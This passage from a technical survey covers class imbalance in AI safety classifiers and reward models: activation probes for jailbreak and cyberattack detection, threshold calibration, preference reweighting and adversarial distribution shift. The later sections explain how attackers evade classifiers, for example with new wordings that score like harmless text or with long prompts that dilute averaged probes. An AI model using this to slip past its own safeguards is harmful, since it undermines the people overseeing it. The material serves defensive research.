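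where $\ell_t$ is the cross-entropy at token $t$. A token with an average logit of 3 gets about 1,100 times the weight of one with an average logit of $-4$. The probe can then treat the innocent opening of a harmful exchange as harmless at little cost, but a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange is expensive. Averaging and weighting each reduced the share of recorded attacks that succeeded, and using both worked best.

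The resulting probe almost matched a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 on those attacks when both were set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Training it on more than a quarter of the available data brought no improvement. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that such a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate guard model with 4 billion parameters.

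In a month-long trial on production traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, which uses more compute, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, the system adds about 1% to compute use, compared with 23.7% for its predecessor.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks using ordinary cross-entropy, without class weights. They weighted the two types of error differently only when choosing the threshold. They minimised a weighted average of error rates in which the false positive rate on ordinary prompts counted ten times as much as the miss rate. If 0.1% of prompts are requests for help with cyberattacks, this weighting treats one miss as about as bad as 100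 false alarms.

The table compares four of the paper's probes with a prompted language model. Most of the probes were trained only on short prompts, but the long test prompts contain hundreds of thousands of tokens. The last column is a weighted average over nine test sets.

| Classifier | False positives, ordinary short prompts | Misses, short attacks | Misses, long attacks | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
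| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 1.05% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 2.38% |
| Attention probe with short windows | 0.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 2.04% |

The linear probe fails on long attacks because averaging over the whole prompt dilutes a short harmful request. Taking the highest score over any ten consecutive tokens largely solves the problem without training on long prompts, which required 22 times as much compute. The improvement comes from changing how the classifier combines information already present in the frozen activations.

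The windowed probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending the 8% of prompts with uncertain probe scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either classifier alone, although Kramár and colleagues warn that the error bars are wide.

Freezing the representation thus also works well for safety classifiers. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) adds some support from a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, with F1 scores of 83% to 99% on three benchmarks. The case for rebalancing the classifier on top is weaker, because Anthropic could generate as many harmful examples as it liked and neither company compared balanced with natural training data.

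Reusing activations also ties a probe to one version of the model. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying language model with an updated one. In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in the affected cases. Resetting the threshold using stored harmless prompts returned the rate to its target without new labels.

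### Why thresholds need graded scores

Setting a threshold works only if the scores vary enough to separate likely harm from doubtful cases. Suppose a guard gives a score of 1 to 80% of harmful texts and 5% of harmless ones, and 0 to everything else. Every threshold between 0 and 1 then gives a false positive rate of 5%. To get down to 1%, it would have to flag only a random fifth of the texts that score 1, and recall would fall from 80% to 16%.

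*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) tested GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a guard model for text and images that writes out its reasoning before each verdict, and found that 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1. When its false positive rate was limited to 1%, the model kept only about a tenth of its recall.

A likely reason is that the model has usually reached its conclusion in the written reasoning before it gives the verdict, so the verdict's probability no longer reflects how strong the evidence was. Averaging several runs would add few intermediate scores, because repeating the reasoning changed only 2.5% of the verdicts on text. Rounding may also contribute, because Na ran the models in bfloat16, a number format in which probabilities above about 0.998 round to 1. Saving the difference between the logits instead would avoid this rounding.

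Na's alternative, ResponseGuard, skips the reasoning and computes one probability in a single pass. It takes 68 milliseconds instead of about 10 seconds, and its F1 score on harmful responses is 0.773, compared with 0.766. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy, was 4.3%. Dividing the logits by a fitted constant reduced this to 1.5%.

The comparison is limited because Na does not report ResponseGuard's recall at the 1% budget and the two guards start from different models. Graded scores can also still produce many false alarms. When ResponseGuard checked answers sentence by sentence with a threshold of 0.5, it interrupted 28.5% of the harmless answers.

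### Calibration of current guards

Prior correction and thresholds based on how serious each type of error is need calibrated probabilities, which current guards often don't provide. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared 13 guards, including their own LLaDA-Guard, and the table shows five of them. Calibration error is averaged over seven datasets and the other two columns over six, with F1 measured at a threshold of 0.5.

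| Guard | Calibration error | AUPRC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 0.927 | 0.849 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 0.873 | 0.781 |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 0.927 | 0.848 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 0.941 | 0.828 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 25.8% | 0.814 | 0.701 |

Qwen3Guard ranks texts best but is worse calibrated than three of the others. The effect is visible in the smaller 4B version's results on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, where it has the highest AUPRC of the 13 guards (0.905) but an F1 of only 0.690. LLaDA-Guard has a lower AUPRC (0.845) but a higher F1 (0.776). Moving Qwen3Guard's threshold would probably close much of this gap in F1, so a poor F1 at a threshold of 0.5 is not a reason to retrain a guard.

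Lek and colleagues trained LLaDA-Guard on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples. The model estimates how probable a text is under each label, and its score is the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities. If the estimates are good, that score is the log likelihood ratio, which a developer can combine with any prevalence of unsafe text.

Some of the measured miscalibration may come from the test sets, which differ in how common harm is and in what counts as harmful. But even LLaDA-Guard's average error of nearly 9 percentage points is nearly 90 times a prevalence of 0.1%. Until a developer has checked a guard's probabilities on real traffic, it is safer to set the threshold by counting how many harmless texts the guard flags.

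### An order in which to try the methods

It makes sense to start with the change that takes the least work and go further only when measurements show that it is needed. The sequence below is based on how much work each step takes and on separate results for each method. No published experiment appears to have tested the full sequence.

1. Train a plain baseline with ordinary cross-entropy on all the audited data, keeping every harmless example. A probe is the cheapest version for a developer with access to the model's activations. The baseline is enough if its recall is acceptable at the highest false positive rate the product can tolerate.

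2. Set the threshold on natural traffic. This is the right fix when the classifier ranks harmful texts well but misses too many, or flags too much, at the default of one half. The sample has to be large: 10,000 harmless prompts contain only about ten false alarms at a target of 0.1%, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. If many harmless texts tie at the top score, the developer needs a guard with graded scores first. Each update to the underlying model calls for a new threshold.

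3. Retrain the classifier's last layer on held-out data balanced across kinds of harm. The sign for this step is that the classifier still misses particular kinds of harm at the chosen threshold, while a new linear classifier on the frozen activations can detect held-out examples of them. If only fine-tuning the model itself makes them detectable, light fine-tuning is the better choice.

4. Add class weights or oversampling if the model still gives low scores to correctly labelled harmful examples in its own training data. That suggests it has not learned them yet, and extra weight can help. If it scores those examples well and misses new ones, it needs more varied examples, and extra weight would mostly encourage memorisation. The developer should train with and without weights from several random seeds and reset the threshold each time. The weights are worth keeping only if recall at the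 same false positive rate rises by more than it varies between seeds.

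## Training a reward model on uneven preference data

A safety classifier trained on skewed data learns how rare harm is, and methods such as logit adjustment correct for that. A reward model trained on preference pairs learns no such prior, but its data can still be very uneven in prompt topics, in who supplies the preferences and in response style. Correcting this unevenness requires different methods, most of which are recent and have been tested in only a few experiments.

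### Why preference pairs have no class prior

Suppose a dataset lists two responses to each prompt, $y^1$ and $y^2$, with a label for the one the annotator preferred. If the preferred response comes first in 80% of the records, the labels look imbalanced by 4 to 1. The Bradley-Terry losses for the two labels are

$$\ell_{\text{first}} = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^1)-r(x,y^2)\big), \qquad \ell_{\text{second}} = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^2)-r(x,y^1)\big).$$

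Listing the same responses in the opposite order turns one expression into the other without changing its value. A developer can therefore reorder records until the labels split evenly, and the total loss and its gradient stay exactly the same. Weighting by label would only emphasise the pairs that happened to have the less common order. (This relies on the model scoring each response separately. A model that reads both responses together can learn to favour a position, so its developer should randomise the order.)

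Logit adjustment by topic has no effect either. If a topic makes up 0.1% of the prompts, the logarithm of its prior is about $-6.9$, and subtracting that raises the reward of every response to those prompts by 6.9. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so this offset cancels, as would any offset that depends only on the prompt. Weighting by topic does change training, because it multiplies each pair's loss by a weight.

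### When an offset in the reward matters

Some reward models learn from single responses labelled good or bad, so they have a class prior. If the model is well calibrated, changing the mix of good and bad examples shifts its logits by roughly a constant $c$. The shift doesn't change which of several responses has the highest logit, because every candidate gets the same $c$.

It makes no difference to the usual objective in reinforcement learning either. That objective is the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The optimum has a well-known form, which Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, apply to single steps of reasoning. For whole responses it is

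$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}.$$

Adding $c$ to every reward multiplies the top and the bottom by $e^{c/\beta}$, which cancels.

The prior matters when someone compares the score with a threshold, for instance to train only on responses that score above 0. The shift can also matter if the reward is a probability instead of a logit. Logits of 2 and 0 correspond to probabilities of 0.88 and 0.50. Subtracting 4 from both logits gives probabilities of 0.12 and 0.02, which keeps the order but shrinks the gap from 0.38 to 0.10. Reinforcement learning with the same $\beta$ would then favour the better response less strongly.

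### Topics, annotators and style

Preference data can be as skewed across topics and sources as image collections are across classes. The open dataset Skywork-Reward-Preference v0.2 combines pairs from seven sources. After removing some faulty records, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, counted 28,285 pairs from the largest source and 42 from the smallest, a ratio of about 673 to 1. *Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (2025) argues that rare kinds of preference get too little training signal, which leaves the reward model overconfident and inconsistent on them. The argument is conceptual, but it matches what happens to rare classes in image networks.

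Preference data is also uneven in style, though less obviously. Singhal and colleagues, as quoted by Wang, Donoway and Murfet, found that annotators preferred the longer response in 56% to 63% of the pairs in open preference datasets. At 60%, the best reward model based only on length would score the longer response $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.4$ higher. Trained reward models often rely on style much more than that.

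RM-Bench, a 1,327-prompt test of reward models, measures this reliance. Each response comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. In the Easy split the correct response has the richer style, in the Normal split the styles match, and in the Hard split the incorrect response has the richer style. Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained Gemma 2 9B, an open language model, on the Skywork pairs and measured accuracies of 87.6% on Easy, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard. On chat prompts, accuracy fell from 90.5% on Easy to 29.9% on Hard, much worse than guessing.

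Length is only one such feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined several and found them unevenly spread between the preferred and rejected responses in widely used training data. Across these features, the preference model's choice differed from that of most human judges in 39.4% of evaluations.

Length predicts the label in preference data without being the reason for it. This problem is closer to the Waterbirds dataset, where the background usually matches the bird, than to a rare class, because the shorter response wins in around 40% of pairs. Reordering the responses cannot remove the association between length and the label, because it reverses both the label and the length difference.

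A developer could instead weight the pairs by whether the preferred response is the longer one. If it is longer in 60% of pairs, weights of 0.83 for those pairs and 1.25 for the others would make length useless as a predictor over the whole dataset. But longer answers are sometimes better because they are more complete, and the weights would suppress that preference too. Length could also still predict the label within a single topic. Both problems appeared when researchers tried a more sophisticated weighting method.

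### Patterning: weights from measured effects

Wang, Donoway and Murfet's method, patterning, weights each pair by its estimated effect on a benchmark. It works as follows:

1. Train a reward model on the unweighted pairs.
2. Sample many slightly different versions of its parameters, staying close to the trained model and favouring versions that fit the data well.
3. For each training pair, measure how its loss varies with the benchmark losses across these versions.
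4. Choose a desired change in the benchmark losses, calculate the weights that should produce it, and retrain the model with them.

If $\phi_i$ is the loss on benchmark split $i$, $\ell_j$ the loss on training pair $j$ and $L$ the average training loss, the estimated effect of giving pair $j$ more weight is

$$\chi_{ij} = -\operatorname{Cov}\big(\phi_i,\;\ell_j - L\big).$$

Suppose the versions that fit a pair unusually well also do well on the Hard split. The covariance is then positive and $\chi_{ij}$ negative, so more weight on that pair should lower the Hard loss. With $\Delta$ as the list of desired changes, $\chi^{\dagger}$ as the pseudo-inverse of the matrix $\chi$ and $\alpha$ as the strength of the correction, the weights are

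$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,\big(\chi^{\dagger}\Delta\big)_j.$$

The main experiment aimed to raise the loss on Easy and lower it on Normal and Hard. A second version set separate targets for five kinds of prompt. The table shows accuracies averaged over five random seeds. The "safety" column covers the Easy split of a group of RM-Bench prompts that look alarming but are harmless, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark.

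| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | Safety, Easy | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Patterning, 3 targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 52.2% | 76.0% |
| Same, refusal pairs reset | 76.7% | 70.7% | 57.0% | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Patterning, 15 targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 94.6% | 73.1% |

With three targets, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard and fell by 14.0 points on Easy. The model became less reliant on style, at least on chat prompts, where it scored 65.5% on Easy and 65.9% on Hard. But average accuracy over the three splits did not improve, and accuracy on the harmless safety prompts fell by 44.1 points.

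Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced most of that fall to 2,112 training pairs, 2.8% of the data, in which annotators preferred a full answer to a refusal no more than half as long. These pairs teach the model not to refuse harmless questions. They also look like length bias, so patterning gave them an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. Resetting their weights to 1 recovered about two-thirds of the loss without reducing the gain on Hard. The correction for a common bias had down-weighted rare, useful pairs, and the harm barely showed in overall accuracy, which fell only 0.4 points.

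Of the weights, 5.3% were negative with three targets and 18.1% with fifteen. For these, Wang, Donoway and Murfet swapped the preferred and rejected responses and used the weight's absolute value. If the model already favours the preferred response by a reward difference of $f$, swapping the labels reverses the gradient and multiplies its size by $e^f$, which is about 20 when $f = 3$. The swapped pairs that the model had ordered correctly with the most confidence therefore produce the largest gradients towards the wrong order. Setting negative weights to zero would be more cautious for safety data, though it might weaken the correction.

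The gain on RM-Bench partly comes from fitting the benchmark, because patterning used losses on that benchmark to set the weights. Accuracy fell in both versions on RewardBench 2, which is a more independent check, although the researchers consulted it when choosing their targets.

The experiments also had no baseline that weighted pairs by the frequency of their topic or source. The closest was a single run with weights based only on length. It raised Hard by 30.0 points but lowered Easy by 41.3 and RewardBench 2 by 9.4. Wang, Donoway and Murfet scaled those weights to match patterning's and did not tune them. The result shows that a crude length correction can overshoot, but a mild one might still work well.

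Better data has achieved more than patterning. The paper also lists published results for two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B. The older, from the Skywork v0.2 series, scores 70.5% on Easy and 49.3% on Hard. Its successor, trained on a curated set of 26 million pairs, scores 97.0% and 86.5%. Few teams can collect that much data, but patterning also takes a lot of compute. Estimating the effects took about 2,000 hours on B200 chips, before any retraining. Reusing the weights on smaller and larger Gemma 2 models raised Hard scores by 16.0 and 13.6 points, but reusing them on Llama 3.1 8B added only 2.8 points.

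### Learning weights from a small target set

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) starts from a small set of trusted preference pairs that represent the intended use. The method trains a reward model on a larger, noisier dataset, then calculates how a small change in each training pair's weight would have changed the loss on the trusted pairs. It adjusts the weights to reduce that loss and repeats the process. Differentiating through a whole training run takes a lot of compute, so the method usually differentiates through segments of 5% to 10% of the run.

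The main test used 155,577 preferences from users of Arena, a website where people compare chatbot answers, for training. The target was 6,796 pairs on science, mathematics and coding (STEM), with another 6,796 held out for testing. Training with learned weights gave a test loss of 0.578, about 15% lower than unweighted training. The best alternative, TRAK, which keeps only the training pairs it scores as most useful, reached 0.619. A model that gave both responses an equal chance of being preferred would have a loss of 0.693, so the predictions of these small reward models, with half a billion parameters, were still uncertain for many pairs.

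The other methods for selecting useful pairs can easily introduce length bias. When two of them kept only a small share of the data, they selected pairs skewed towards longer preferred responses, and the test loss rose sharply.

Learned weights can also reduce the influence of bad labels, which ordinary frequency weights cannot do. Driss and colleagues added training pairs that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users, and learned weights restored the reward model's performance in almost all cases.

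A team with only a few trusted pairs has to decide whether to train on them or use them to set the weights. Driss and colleagues tested both options against a split that reserved 250 pairs for setting the weights and trained on the rest. The split had the lowest test loss at every budget they tried, from about 1,700 STEM pairs to 6,796. They didn't test smaller budgets, so a team with 300 pairs about a rare harm can't assume the same split would work.

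The weights can be a simple function of each pair's text instead of a separate number for every pair. A function learned on 45,000 human preferences plus some STEM pairs also improved training when applied to the full Arena set and to models with up to 7 billion parameters. Similarly, for models that score individual reasoning steps, *DreamPRM-1.5* (2025) either learns one weight per example, within fixed limits, or trains a small network to calculate the weights from the reward model's representation.

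Driss and colleagues compared their method with unweighted training, three selection methods, a short-horizon version of learned weights and fine-tuning on the target pairs. They did not compare it with weights based on topic frequency, so it is unclear how much of the gain from learned weights requires the extra computation. This baseline would be easy to add if the pairs had topic labels. *PVminerLLM2* (2026), which extracts information from patients' messages, puts effective-number weights inside a preference loss and sets each example's weight by the rarest category it contains. Zhao and Thrampoulidis note that practitioners often use a softer version of inverse-frequency weights, raising the frequency to a power between 0 and 1 that they tune on validation data.

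Long training could weaken the effect of both kinds of learned weights, as it does with ordinary class weights. Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained for one epoch, and Driss and colleagues used early stopping.

### When annotators disagree

Uneven numbers of annotators matter most when annotators want different things. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, study groups that have different goals but all dislike unsafe behaviour. They prove that if every group dislikes unsafe behaviour strongly enough, a single reward model trained on unlimited data will rank safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour, however uneven the groups are. They also prove that once one group supplies a large enough share of the data, the model ranks everything exactly as that group does.

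The threshold depends on what the groups disagree about. Let $T$ be the number of behaviours to rank. For every pair that the groups order differently, count how many other behaviours the largest group places between the two, and let $N$ be the smallest of these counts. The learned ranking matches the largest group's whenever its share of the data exceeds

$$\frac{T-1}{T+N}.$$

With ten behaviours, the threshold is 90% if the groups disagree about two behaviours that are adjacent in the largest group's ranking, and 75% if at least two others always lie between the behaviours they disagree about. Lin and Brown tested this on simulated robots, with the majority supplying ten times as much data as the others. In one task, the majority preferred standing still to running fast, and everyone wanted to avoid certain areas. The learned reward favoured safe behaviour but overvalued what the majority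 liked.

Weighting cannot make a single reward model satisfy both groups, because it can only change whose preference wins. To serve both, the model needs some information about the user. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, give it a learned code for each user and examples of that user's earlier choices, then train it in three stages:

1. Train one reward model on everyone's preferences.
2. Fine-tune a copy on each minority group's preferences to create a specialist.
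3. Starting from one of the minority specialists, train a single model on all the data to match the preference probabilities of the model that suits each pair's group, while still learning from the original labels.

This method requires group labels only during training. The table compares it with simpler methods on two datasets. In PersonalLLM, the minority is the 15% of users whose preferences are least common. DSP has three minority preference types, each held by 5% of users.

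| Method | PersonalLLM, minority | PersonalLLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| With user information | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Same, minority given more weight | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| Same, then fine-tuned on minority only | 86.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 49.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

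The ordinary model scores 31.5% on the DSP minorities, far below chance, because it predicts the majority's choice for everyone. User information accounts for most of the improvement. Simple group weighting adds about three more points for the minority, and PAFO adds less than two beyond that. Weighting improved both groups on PersonalLLM and traded one group's accuracy for another's only on DSP, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as such a trade. Weighting is therefore a sensible first choice for a team that doesn't want to train several specialists.

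Fine-tuning only on minority examples resembles deferred reweighting, except that the second stage drops the common examples. Dropping them cut majority accuracy on DSP by 29 points, which is a strong reason to keep some common pairs in any late training on rare preferences.

### Optimising for the worst-served group

Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, is Sagawa and colleagues' method for reducing the loss of the worst-served group. If $L_g$ is the average loss on group $g$, each training step raises the weights $q_g$ of the groups that are doing badly,

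$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta L_h}},$$

where $\eta$ is a step size, and then updates the model on the weighted loss. A rare group that the model already handles well gets no special treatment. Ramesh and colleagues adapted the idea to preference pairs. As *FinRegQA-EU* (2026) describes their method, it also scales the weights by group size so that small groups are not at a disadvantage.

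A group's loss can stay high because its annotators disagree, even when the model has nothing more to learn. Suppose annotators agree 95% of the time on one group of pairs and 60% of the time on another. Even a model that predicts these percentages perfectly would have average losses of about 0.20 and 0.67. Group DRO would keep adding weight to the second group, although nothing could lower its loss further. PAFO's third stage is less prone to this because its target is what a specialist achieved on the group's data. A developer using group DRO could similarly subtract a specialist's loss from each group's loss before updating the weights.

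Small groups also make the loss estimates noisy. In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to label passages in messages between patients and clinicians, using only 1,268 training sentences. Standard group DRO lowered the F1 score for the main categories by an average of 1.9 points in the three smaller Llama models. Their version averages each group's loss over many steps and gives extra weight only to groups that remain difficult, without reducing the weight of the others. On average, it scored 1.1 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning and 2.2 points higher than standard group DRO. The experiments used ordinary supervised training, so the benefit for preference pairs is uncertain.

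*TPO* (2026) combines robustness to group weights, changes in the prompts and errors in the preference labels. It builds on direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In the ordinary version, training can keep lowering the loss by widening the gap between the two responses. *TPO* proves that, with its allowance for wrong labels, widening the gap forever no longer keeps lowering the loss. That growth makes ordinary weights lose their effect, so the same change might help group weights keep theirs, although the proof does not address this.

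### Thumbs up and thumbs down

Products often collect a thumbs up or thumbs down on a single response instead of a comparison. One label can then be much rarer than the other, so class imbalance returns. Some methods train a language model directly on this feedback, using the loss

$$\ell_{\text{up}} = -\log\sigma(r-\delta), \qquad \ell_{\text{down}} = -\log\sigma(\delta-r), \qquad r = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

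The reference point $\delta$ separates good rewards from bad ones. Its choice matters here because $\pi$ must remain a probability distribution, so training cannot correct a poor $\delta$ by adding the same constant to every reward.

*Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that $\delta$ drifts towards the more common label if it is the average reward over all the examples in a batch. Suppose a batch has 10 liked responses with an average reward of 1 and 90 disliked ones with an average of $-1$. The overall average is $-0.8$, while the midpoint between the two groups is 0. With $\delta = -0.8$, a typical liked response has a loss of 0.15 and a typical disliked one has a loss of 0.60. With $\delta = 0$, both have a loss of 0.31. The liked responses already have less influence on training because they are rare, and the drift reduces it further.

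Ma and colleagues keep a separate running average for each label and set $\delta$ to the midpoint, which remains stable when a batch contains few examples of one label. They developed this for personalisation, where the liked examples are one user's writing and the disliked examples are the much larger body of other people's writing. They also average the loss over each label separately so that the larger group does not dominate the total, which a stable $\delta$ would not prevent.

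### Scoring individual reasoning steps

Class imbalance also affects process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. Agrawal and colleagues report that in PRM800K, a large set of human judgements on mathematical reasoning, 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct but only 14.2% of the full solutions are. One wrong step makes the whole solution incorrect. If errors were independent, a solution with six steps would be correct only $0.731^6 \approx 15\%$ of the time.

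They argue that training with cross-entropy on such data makes models judge too many steps correct. The table shows how four process reward models treat correct and incorrect steps, along with the balanced error calculated from their figures.

| Model | Correct steps accepted | Incorrect steps rejected | Balanced error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% | 37.0% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 41.7% |
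| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% | 32.9% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% | 36.9% |

Three of the four process reward models accept far too many incorrect steps, while GenPRM-7B rejects too many correct ones. GenPRM-7B's balanced error is almost identical to Qwen-PRM-7B's, so the two may differ more in their thresholds than in how well they distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones. Adjusting the threshold is therefore worth trying before retraining. Class imbalance alone also seems too small to explain the errors. If the 26.9% of steps not labeled correct were all incorrect, the ratio of correct to incorrect steps would be 2.7 to 1, which corresponds to a logit shift of only 1.

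An offset can also change which solution ranks highest. If a developer sums the step scores, a constant offset of 0.5 per step adds 2 more points to a ten-step solution than to a six-step one. Averaging the scores or using the lowest one avoids this.

Agrawal and colleagues maintain that accepting incorrect answers does more harm than rejecting correct ones, but for any realistic reward model both do harm. They consider a reward model that only accepts or rejects, with a developer picking at random among the accepted answers. If a share $\pi$ of all answers is correct, and the model accepts a share $R$ of the correct ones and $F$ of the incorrect ones, the chance of picking a correct answer from a large sample approaches the model's precision, $\pi R/(\pi R+(1-\pi)F)$. Any $F$ above zero keeps this chance below 100%, even if $R = 1$. If the model never accepts an incorrect answer, the chance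 is 100% even when $R$ is low, and rejecting correct answers only means that the developer needs more samples. A realistic model accepts some incorrect answers, so rejecting correct ones also lowers its precision. With $\pi = 0.2$ and $F = 0.47$, lowering $R$ from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of a correct pick from 35% to 21%.

Agrawal and colleagues' method, PRISM, removes this imbalance by replacing labels on single steps with pairs of steps, one correct and one incorrect, that follow the same partial solution. The model is then trained on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. The researchers took about 26,000 pairs from PRM800K and expanded them to about 220,000 by using later steps from the same solution as incorrect next steps. A later step may be mathematically valid but come too soon, so this could teach the model to penalise solutions that legitimately skip ahead.

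PRISM lowered the share of incorrect steps accepted on PRMBench, a benchmark of step-level errors, from 69.3% to 47.1%. Acceptance depends on a score threshold, and a pairwise loss doesn't fix the overall level of the scores, so part of the drop could come from a shift in that level. Agrawal and colleagues also report accuracy gains of up to 22% when the model guides a search and up to 33% when it picks among several answers. These gains are more convincing because they depend more on ranking than on the level of the scores.

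Repeating the rare labels does little. In *Athena*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) recommend showing examples with incorrect steps more often, but showing them twice as often raised their model's score only from 74.8 to 75.2, and showing them ten times as often gave 74.9. They also trained the model on about 600,000 questions with labels for whole answers before using about 5,000 examples with step labels. This order resembles deferral, but they chose it because step labels are expensive.

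Better labels may help more than repetition. A common automatic method marks a step as correct if a language model can reach the right answer from it in at least one of several attempts. A strong model can often recover from a mistake, so some incorrect steps are labeled "correct", which makes the rare "incorrect" class smaller. Wang, Liu and colleagues kept only the steps that a weak and a strong model labeled the same way. In a check on 50 problems, label accuracy was 94.1%, compared with 78.2% for the weak model alone and 83.4% for the strong one.

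## When attackers choose the inputs

The methods in the earlier sections assume that inputs reach a classifier for reasons unrelated to its mistakes. A rare duck, for example, does not appear more often because the classifier fails to recognise it. But people who want a harmful answer look for requests that the classifier misses, and they reuse the ones that work.

Designers of spam filters have long faced this problem. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) points out that nearly all data-mining algorithms assume the data don't depend on what the data miner does, and that in spam and fraud detection, performance can fall quickly after deployment as an adversary learns to defeat the classifier. The paper treats the problem as a game and computes the classifier that does best against the adversary's best strategy. This classifier greatly outperformed an ordinary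 one on spam, though only against an adversary who kept to the moves in the paper's model. *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning* (Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton) describes the cycle that follows, in which the adversary changes strategy, the defender updates the classifier, and the adversary changes again.

### Why label shift fails

Under label shift, harmful requests become more or less common but look the same as before. An attacker changes how they look. Let $P$ be the distribution of harmful requests in training and $Q$ their distribution in use, and suppose harmless text stays the same. Converting a training probability $p$ into the right probability $p'$ then takes one more factor than the prior correction has:

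$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}\cdot\frac{Q(x\mid\text{harmful})}{P(x\mid\text{harmful})}.$$

Under label shift, the last factor equals 1. If a wording accounts for 1 in 100,000 harmful requests in training and 1 in 5 in use, the factor is 20,000. For wordings that attackers have abandoned, it is close to 0. Adding a constant to the logits cannot correct for a factor that differs from text to text, and the developer cannot estimate that factor before seeing the new requests.

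Ordinary users have no reason to change how they write, so the false positive rate usually stays where the developer set it. Recall can collapse while the number of complaints about false alarms stays the same.

### A surge of familiar requests and a new form

Prior correction still works for a surge of familiar requests. The table uses the earlier classifier, which has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and whose developer estimates prevalence from the share of traffic it flags. The classifier flags the new form only 1% of the time, the same rate as harmless text.

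| Situation | True prevalence | Share flagged | Estimated prevalence | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual traffic | 0.1% | 1.09% | 0.1% | 90% |
| Surge of familiar requests | 1% | 1.89% | 1% | 90% |
| Extra requests in a new form | 1% | 1.09% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| All attackers switch to the new form | 0.1% | 1.00% | 0% | 1% |

The estimate reflects the surge, but an equally large increase in requests in the new form leaves the share of requests flagged unchanged. If existing attackers switch to the new form, that share falls. A system that updates its prevalence estimate from unlabelled traffic, as Alsulaimawi proposes, could respond by flagging fewer requests.

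Lowering the threshold by hand would not help much either. As long as the new requests score like harmless text, flagging 10% of them means flagging about 10% of harmless text too. To notice the change, the developer needs labels for some of the traffic that the classifier let through. These labels can come from random samples, user reports or a slower review of the model's responses.

### Attackers repeat what works

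A simple model shows how quickly a rare kind of request can become common if it gets past the classifier. Suppose that people repeat each kind of request in proportion to how often it succeeded. If kind $k$ makes up a share $f_k$ of harmful requests and the classifier misses a fraction $m_k$ of them, its share in the next round is

$$f_k' = \frac{f_k\,m_k}{\sum_j f_j\,m_j}.$$

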